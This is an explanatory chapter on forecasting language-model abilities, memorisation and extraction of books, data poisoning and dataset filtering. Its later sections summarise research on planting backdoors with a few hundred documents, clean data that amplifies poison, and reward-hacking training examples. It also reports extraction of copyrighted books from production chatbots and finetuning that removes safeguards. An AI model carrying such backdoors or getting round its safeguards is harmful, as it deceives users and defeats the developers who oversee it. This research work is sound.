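Developers have to guess what a language model might be able to do and then find a prompt that gets it to do it. GPT-3 answered 14% of the questions in WebQuestions correctly when the prompt contained no examples, 25% when it contained one, and 42% when it contained 64. A tester who used no examples would have missed about two thirds of the questions GPT-3 could answer.

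Adding examples to a prompt does not always raise the score. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples, 73% with one and 86% with fifteen. The smallest of the eight models fell from 43% with no examples to 22% with fifteen. A prompt that works well for a small trial model can therefore be the wrong one for the full-sized model.

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that fails might succeed with a different prompt. The developer's list of abilities at release is therefore incomplete. For example, chain-of-thought prompting appeared nearly two years after GPT-3, so GPT-3's original results could not include its effects. For a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software, a failed test is weak reassurance unless the testers have tried hard to make the model succeed.

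In-context learning also means that a model's abilities can change during use. Olsson and colleagues warn that this makes behaviour after a long context harder to anticipate. For example, a user can give a current model a 100,000-token manual written after the developer tested the model, and the model may then be able to do things it could not do without the manual.

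## Can a model's abilities be forecast before it is trained?

Developers can forecast the loss of a large training run quite accurately from small ones. Forecasting the finished model's abilities also requires working out how loss translates into abilities, and those forecasts have been much less reliable. Ability forecasts matter more for safety, because a developer who knew that the next model would have a dangerous ability could prepare before training it.

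### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of loss is OpenAI's for GPT-4, which the company described in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of smaller models with the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this formula to their losses:

loss = a × compute^(−b) + c

The constant c is the floor, like E in the Chinchilla law. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the forecast. The test text was code from OpenAI's own codebase, which was not in the training data.

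Suppose three trial runs, each with 100 times the compute of the one before, have losses of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The second drop is half the first. If the drops keep halving, the loss will be 1.25 after another hundredfold increase in compute and 1.125 after a 10,000-fold increase, approaching a floor of 1.0. If the third run's loss had been measured as 1.52, the same method would forecast 1.18 after the 10,000-fold increase, so an error of 0.02 in one trial run would change the forecast by about 0.05.

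The forecast also depends on the large run using the same methods and data as the small ones. OpenAI published only this forecast, so the report provides little evidence of how often such forecasts fail.

### Forecasting programming and exam scores

OpenAI also forecast one of GPT-4's abilities, solving the short programming problems in a test called HumanEval. It based the forecast on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For each model, it took the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that pass a problem's tests, and averaged it across problems. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible even while a model fails nearly every time, if the developer makes enough attempts to measure it.

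The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Most of its forecasts were good, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

The same report describes a task on which a simple extrapolation would have failed. In "hindsight neglect", the model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision. For example, a woman pays $100 for a 5% chance of winning $200, and she wins. The bet was bad, because it was worth only $10 on average. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task, apparently because they judged the bets by their outcomes, but GPT-4 got almost everything right.

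Meta forecast Llama 3.1 405B's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two steps. It first used compute to predict how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that into a percentage of correct answers. The forecast covered a 10,000-fold increase in compute and was only slightly too low. However, Meta fitted the S-shaped curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, which were already good at such questions. Developers can't do this for an ability that no earlier model has.

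### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, among its examples. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than that, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP scored far above it.

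Another example is judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did little better than chance at this, and Brown and colleagues suspected its design, which reads text only from left to right. But PaLM, which reads text the same way, did better than chance with 540 billion parameters. Someone who had seen only the scores up to GPT-3's size would have had good reason to think that scaling did not help.

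Wei and colleagues also noticed that on several tasks the loss on the correct answers was already improving while the score was still at chance. They did not think this explained the jumps, and they could not use it to predict where the next jump would come.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. In this table, each model has half the loss of the one above it:

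| Loss per answer token | Each token right (p) | Average number right out of 10 | Whole answer right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 2.0 | 0.00001% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 8.2 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 9.5 | 61% |

The average number of correct tokens rises from the first row onwards, but the score for whole answers stays near zero for three rows and then jumps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, the model in the second row has a 97% chance of scoring exactly zero.

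The published results fit this explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, the improvement with model size became much smoother.

They could also produce jumps on purpose in image classifiers, including networks that recognize MNIST digits. If the two MNIST networks described earlier, with error rates of 4.7% and 0.95%, had to classify 100 digits in a row without a mistake, the first would succeed about 0.8% of the time and the second about 38%.

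All-or-nothing scoring explains only part of the sudden improvement in GPT-3's two-digit addition, because the answers are so short. Without examples, the scores of the five models in the earlier table rise from 0.7% to 76.9%. If each answer had three digits, and the models got each digit right or wrong independently, the accuracy per digit would be about 19%, 21%, 29%, 54% and 92%. That rise is smoother, but most of it still comes in the last two steps. The improvement also looks more sudden because OpenAI trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

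A more basic objection is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten goes to the wrong account, so a model that improves from the third row of the table to the last has become useful for something it could not do before. Smooth progress in per-token accuracy makes this jump easier to forecast in principle, but the forecast has to be very precise. For an answer of 100 tokens, 99% accuracy per token gives a success rate of 37%, and 99.5% gives 61%.

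### Thresholds in loss

Changing the scoring rule does not remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points during training. Models with the same pretraining loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On MMLU and the GSM8K word problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose.

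Du and colleagues still found a threshold for MMLU when they gave partial credit for the probability a model assigned to the correct option. This is the strongest evidence against the view that emergence is only an effect of how answers are scored. The value of 2.2 is specific to their setup, because it depends on their test text and tokenizer.

A model's loss can fall smoothly even if it gains individual abilities suddenly. If a model learns thousands of separate skills, each abruptly but at different times, as in Michaud and colleagues' account of scaling, the average loss over all of them falls smoothly. Scores on a test that needs one particular skill would then jump at some threshold, and the total loss would not predict the jump.

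Finetuning can give some warning of a new ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that still scored at chance on a task and finetuned them on examples of it. After finetuning, the jump in scores appeared in smaller models, and using more examples moved it to smaller models still. By extrapolating back to zero examples, they could in some cases predict whether a future model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. If training compute grows 5× a year, that is less than a year's notice.

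### Most task scores do not follow a simple law

Jumps are only one way a forecast can go wrong. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results on 46 tasks and found that scores improved in line with pretraining loss on 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

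Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse the conclusion about which of two pretraining datasets was better. Most of these models were small, and some of the tasks may have been too hard for them, so the 39% figure may not hold for the largest models. Still, it shows that the successful forecasts in company reports are a poor guide to what happens on an arbitrary task.

Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers, as a 2024 follow-up by Schaeffer and colleagues found. Suppose a small model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra a probability of 10% and Sydney 5%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives Canberra 20% and Sydney 25%. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, at 1.61 instead of 2.30, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer would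 have to forecast the probability of every plausible wrong answer as well as the right one.

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks, because some of the errors on individual tasks cancel out. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), Owen extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average of a collection of hard BIG-bench tasks and 18 points for a single task. The abilities that worry safety researchers, such as breaking into computer systems, are closer to single tasks and therefore harder to predict.

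A conversion from loss to scores also goes out of date. In Ivanov's study, open-weight models' scores on Epoch AI's index rose 6.9 points a year at equal loss. A forecast that used a two-year-old conversion would be about 14 points too low, even if it predicted the loss exactly.

### What a loss of 0.76 means

In November 2026 OpenAI again treated loss as central to this question. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, considers progress in loss the key to understanding progress in AI, because he sees most AI techniques as ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good predictor can store likely tokens in very few bits.

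overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main loss figures, which OpenAI measured on its own code. Taking e^(−loss) turns each into the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
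| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The improvement from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens it makes the correct text about 3 million times as probable (e^(100 × 0.15)). It also reduces the compressed size of the same code by about 16%.

The typical probability is also an average over tokens that vary widely in predictability. Closing brackets and repeated names are nearly certain, and most of the loss comes from places where the programmer made a real choice. If 80% of the tokens were certain and only the other 20% contributed to the loss, the typical probability on that 20% would have more than doubled, from about 1% to 2.2%.

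Nobody could have predicted a model's mathematical ability from its loss. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. One such forecast links a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 with "transformative" abilities, but that term is too vague to check against a result.

According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Pachocki acknowledges some of these limits, namely the gap between loss and concrete tests of ability and the unknown floor on loss.

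The floor makes even the first step, from compute to loss, uncertain here. Assume that each tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the loss above the floor, as under the corrected Chinchilla law. That law was fitted to general text, so this is only an illustration of how much the floor matters:

| Assumed floor for OpenAI's code | Extra compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 13× |
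| 0.6 | about 40× |
| 0.7 | about 1,000× |

If the floor were 0.7, most of the range that Pachocki points to would be out of reach altogether.

A high loss does not prove that a model is weak. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z because it gives zero probability to any token containing one. A single such token in the test text would make the model's loss infinite.

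### A break in early 2026

OpenAI's record covers 13 models. Cotra and Denain at METR fitted two straight lines to it, with a break in February 2026, and found a speed-up from 0.022 a year to 0.156. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. The size of the speed-up depends on the method, and METR now puts it at roughly four to ten times, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

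Steady scaling would produce the opposite. With compute growing 5× a year, the remaining loss above the floor falls by about a quarter each year under the corrected Chinchilla law. Each year's drop is smaller than the last, so the curve should flatten.

At the rate since the break, a loss of 0.76 would reach Pachocki's range in about five to six months, compared with about three years or more at the older rate.

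In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a fairly ordinary explanation that gw thinks METR should have included. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a base model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had enough time to fix its problems, apply the saved-up research and then use compute it already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations should have to be more plausible.

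The long-run average gives this account some support. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from autumn 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen by about 0.04 a year on average since GPT-4. That is about twice the rate before the break and a quarter of the rate after it. If OpenAI had trained a new base model each time its research improved, the same total progress might have followed a nearly straight line.

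If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall should slow down once the backlog is gone, but if research has become faster, the fall should continue in later models. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there is a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model, so the slowdown had not begun by November.

### Problems with the measurement

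Some of the break could come from how OpenAI measured loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text into tokens using the same vocabulary, but GPT-4o used a newer, larger one. thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this change.

A change of vocabulary would matter because the loss is measured per token. Suppose that GPT-4's vocabulary cuts a piece of code into 1,000 tokens, with a loss of 0.91 per token and so a total of 910. A larger vocabulary has more long tokens, so it might cut the same code into 950. A new model that predicts the code equally well would still have a total loss of 910, but its loss per token would be 0.96. If its loss were 0.90 per token, its total loss would be about 6% lower than GPT-4's, but the chart would show an improvement of only about 1%.

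Such a vocabulary change would have hidden progress around 2024, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It could not produce the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the vocabulary again. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but thezvi doubts it. All the models predict the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would tend to shift the whole curve. A small sample can still distort the differences between models, for instance if a few files use a tool that appears only in the newer models' training data.

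The text used for OpenAI's chart is all code. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) criticised measuring loss on a single undivided body of text, because any such body mixes many kinds of language. Their benchmark, *Paloma*, measures loss separately on 546 of them. A developer that adds more code to its training mix could lower its loss on code while its predictions of medical or legal text stay the same, and OpenAI's chart would show that as general progress.

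### Ability scores did not bend with the loss

According to thezvi, OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. But ability scores kept rising, even after the first reasoning models. On Epoch AI's index, they rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed these gains.

The opposite mismatch occurred in 2026, when loss began to fall several times faster but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a break in trend, according to Techkoll. METR had expected a break because it thinks loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

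METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a note of 5 December 2026, which the organisation describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long answer to reason, check and correct themselves. Improving either skill raises test scores, but only better text prediction lowers the loss. METR thinks the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. If so, scores could have risen steadily while the main source of the improvement changed.

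Earlier results fit this reading. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of ability and found that progress on three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, a machine learning test in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had concentrated on other kinds of work.

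The explanation still depends on a coincidence, because one source of progress has to slow down at about the time the other speeds up. This may be less unlikely than it sounds, since both draw on the same company's researchers and chips. The explanation can be tested by making models answer briefly. If METR is right, their scores should then show a break in early 2026, as the loss does.

### Anthropic's curve

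Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026. Only the curve's shape can be compared with OpenAI's. In an update to its analysis, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, one reason METR gives for the difference is that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

This comparison favours gw's account of OpenAI's break, because the sharpest bend is at the company that had stopped improving its base models, where a backlog would have built up. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also sped up slightly.

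Kaplan, who published Anthropic's curve, considers loss an excellent research tool and says it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. To check such forecasts, outsiders would need to know how much compute went into each model. When OpenAI's chart came out, Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute instead of date on the horizontal axis. That plot would show whether the models of 2026 lie further along the old scaling curve because OpenAI used more compute, or below it because OpenAI found better methods.

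## What do models take from training data that nobody has read?

A developer can measure a model's loss precisely without knowing what the model learned from any particular document. Developers can't realistically find out by reading the documents, because one person reading without breaks would need about 99,000 years to finish the training text of Llama 3.1 405B.

Auditors therefore rely on programs and samples. Matic and colleagues trained a classifier to find the web addresses of pages about subjects that European data protection law treats as especially sensitive, such as health, religion and sexual orientation. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that it flagged 155 million of a billion addresses from Common Crawl. A hospital's page about diabetes and a patient's diary both count as sensitive, so the audit doesn't measure how much of the material is private.

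*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes a search for names, faces and other personal information in 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. The auditors worked from a 0.1% sample, and even those 12.8 million samples were hard to check individually. A sample like this gives good estimates of how much common material a collection contains, but it easily misses rare material. If a collection contained 250 dangerous documents, a random 0.1% sample would have about a 22% chance of including any of them.

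### Testing for memorised text

A model has memorised a passage if its parameters store that passage in some form. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, long enough that a match by chance is very unlikely.

Because a model's output is partly random, the same prompt may reproduce a passage once and fail the next time. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate the chance of success by multiplying together the probabilities that the model gives to the 50 correct tokens. If each token had a probability of 90%, the chance would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They count a passage as memorised if the chance is at least 0.1%,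 which is the result when each token has a probability of about 87%.

Ordinary text falls far below that threshold. At a loss of 2, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%, so the chance of getting 50 in a row is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on books published after the models' training ended. In one novel, no passage had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

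In 2022 Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation grows with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and prompt length. Because repetition increases memorisation, developers have another reason to remove duplicates before training. They should also expect a model to memorise more of a scarce text when they make more passes over it.

### How much fits into a parameter

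Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the most a model can store. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. The sequences contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only by storing information about that particular sequence.

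When there were few sequences, the models stored all of them. As the number of sequences grew, the total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 sequences. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the parameters raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so the models did not use most of the extra precision to store sequences.

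The figure depends on the test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, and the lower value comes from models that memorised invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for a different family of models trained on random labels.

If Llama 3.1 405B can also store 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is about 1.5 trillion bits, or 0.09 bits for each of its 15.6 trillion training tokens. This is an extrapolation, because the model is about 20,000 times larger than any that Morris and colleagues tested on random data. At a loss of 2 nats, a token of real text carries about 2.9 bits that the model can't predict. Even if the model used its parameters for nothing else, it could store only about 3% of its training text word for word.

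But 3% of that text equals about 3.6 million novels of 100,000 words each. The limit means that a model can't memorise most of its training data, but it could still memorise any particular book.

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text after carefully removing duplicates. Once the dataset was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than unseen passages. They completed some passages correctly only because the text was predictable. From these results, the team estimates that if a model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, a standard test cannot tell whether an average passage was in its training data. An outsider therefore has little chance of finding out from the model whether its developer used a typical document.

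### Whole books

The web contains many copies of popular books and many more quotations from them, so they are not typical documents. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the chance of extraction at every step.

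Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. The average hides very large differences between books, as two of them show. The table gives the share of each book that lies in passages with at least the stated chance of extraction:

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
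| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The two Llama models are almost the same size, so size can't explain why the newer one memorised so much more of *Harry Potter*. Meta trained the newer model on roughly ten times as much text, which probably included more copies of the book or more passes over it. For *Sandman Slim*, size made no clear difference, and the smallest model did slightly better in the last column.

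Cooper and colleagues then generated nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only the first few words.

Commercial chatbots' safeguards against this do not always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They extracted the text from Gemini and Grok without trying to get around the safeguards. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it.

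Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright. But most attempts to extract copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and the researchers had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. They also used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models.

### A disputed 90%

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah et al., March 2026) reported that after further training on novels, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of other copyrighted books from plot summaries alone.

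Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects the headline figure. Liu and colleagues counted any match of five or more words, such as "two cups on the table", which a good writer of English could produce by chance. They also pooled 100 attempts at every excerpt, so the models wrote about 100 times as much text as the book contains. And the summaries, which were half as long as the excerpts, could reveal some of the wording.

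Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports much of this criticism. When they trained on one author and tested on others, the matches covered 49% of a book on average. About 77% of that coverage came from matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% of it, or roughly 3% of a book, came from stretches of at least 50 words. Their two comparisons with unrelated books put chance matches well below their results. But these comparisons would not show how much wording leaks through the summaries, because they use text written for other books.

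For a few books the evidence is much stronger. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in stretches of at least 50 words.

Liu and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 405B before and after post-training. The base model reproduced a lot of text from the tested books and the post-trained model reproduced very little, but further training on one novelist's work brought most of the text back. The exact amounts are open to the same objections, but Cooper agrees that further training can bring out text that a model memorised earlier, so a chatbot that refuses to recite a book may still have memorised it.

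### Two hundred and fifty planted documents

Anyone can publish a web page that may end up in a model's training data. Data poisoning means planting text in that data to change the model. The text can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

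Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of the training data that an attacker controls. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the others on half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger.

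The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

The difference between a number and a percentage is enormous for large models. Here is how many documents an attacker would need under each assumption, starting from the result for the smallest model:

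| Training data | If the percentage has to stay the same | If the number stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | about 5,400 | 250 |
| 15.6 trillion tokens (Llama 3.1 405B) | about 325,000 | 250 |

If the number of documents an attacker needed grew with the training set, scale would protect a model, because few attackers could plant 325,000 documents unnoticed. If 250 documents are enough at any scale, the attacker's work stays the same while the defender has to search more text to find them.

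The last row extrapolates far beyond the experiments, because Llama 3.1 405B trained on 60 times as much text as the largest model in the study. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Nobody has shown that the two effects still cancel out at the scale of current models.

The backdoors were also simple. Besides gibberish, the team tested a switch from English to German and, in a separate experiment on post-training data, a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. In that experiment, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A backdoor that makes an AI agent carry out a complicated plan might need many more poisoned examples.

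Two other conditions favoured the attack. Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, so the documents did not have to pass filtering and selection, which kept only about one web document in 80 for Olmo 3. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Defenders also have an advantage, because an attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

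### When clean data strengthens the poison

Inspecting a suspicious dataset by itself may not be enough. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data can have almost no effect on its own but create a backdoor once clean data is added.

Their simplest case uses the handwritten digits of MNIST. They took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to one corner of each and labelled them all "7". The training data also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The trained network classified only 9.8% of new, patched pictures of these four digits as 7. When the team added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without patches to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

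In the poisoned pictures, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so either the patch or the digit's shape could account for the label "7". From these pictures alone, the network mostly links the label to the shapes. The clean pictures show the same shapes with other labels, so only the patch can account for the "7". The network then labels other digits "7" too when they carry the patch.

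The same thing happened in language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that all contained the name Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the first 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

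They also tried examples of reward hacking, each with a system prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grader. After training on these examples alone, the 8-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When 80% of the training examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, the rate did not change.

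So a developer who trains a test model on a dataset and sees nothing wrong has not shown that the dataset is safe to combine with others. However, the evidence comes from further training of small models, usually with a much larger share of poisoned data than in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. The clean data also had to closely resemble the poisoned data, and unrelated instructions alone did not produce the effect. It is unclear whether a similar effect occurs in pretraining, where most documents have little in common with the planted ones.

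### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also remove text about dangerous subjects before training. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further and undo the safeguards from post-training, often within a few hundred steps. Undoing the safeguards reveals less if the model never learned about those subjects.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter had two stages:

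1. A program looked for technical terms from a list. It kept every document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed everything the list had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

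O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. The original test was a poor measure of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version in which the model rates each answer on its own. The filtered models scored at chance on that version, and their results on other subjects were not noticeably worse.

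The main test was to train the filtered models further on the missing subject. After 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, they still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards offered. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

This is still modest protection in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be harder, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. They do not know how much text a real attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

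Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. This follows from in-context learning, and it matters for models that can search the web. A post-training method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful subjects helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. But someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, so the extra danger may be small.

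Removing bad examples works less well for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, than for facts. In earlier studies, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that facts are different because they are precise and come from few documents, while a model can be abusive without special knowledge. This unconfirmed hypothesis would explain both sets of results.

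### Removing words instead of documents

An otherwise useful document may contain a dangerous passage. Removing the whole document loses useful text, but keeping it may teach the model more than expected. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in English pages, although its developers had tried to train it only on English. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They either let the model read the unwanted tokens without training on them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

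Researchers chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it from the training data while preserving the rest of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing individual tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than removing whole documents did. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance, with no noticeable drop in other subjects. These models also answered health questions correctly a tenth as often as models trained on unfiltered data.

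The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with scale. An unfiltered model needed about a 7,000th of the compute to predict medical text as well as a token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters. Compared with a model trained after filtering out whole documents, it needed about a 30th. The exact factor of 7,000 seems to rely on extending a trend line, because at 20 tokens per parameter, a 7,000th of the compute would train a model with about 22 million parameters, and the smallest model in the study had 61 million.

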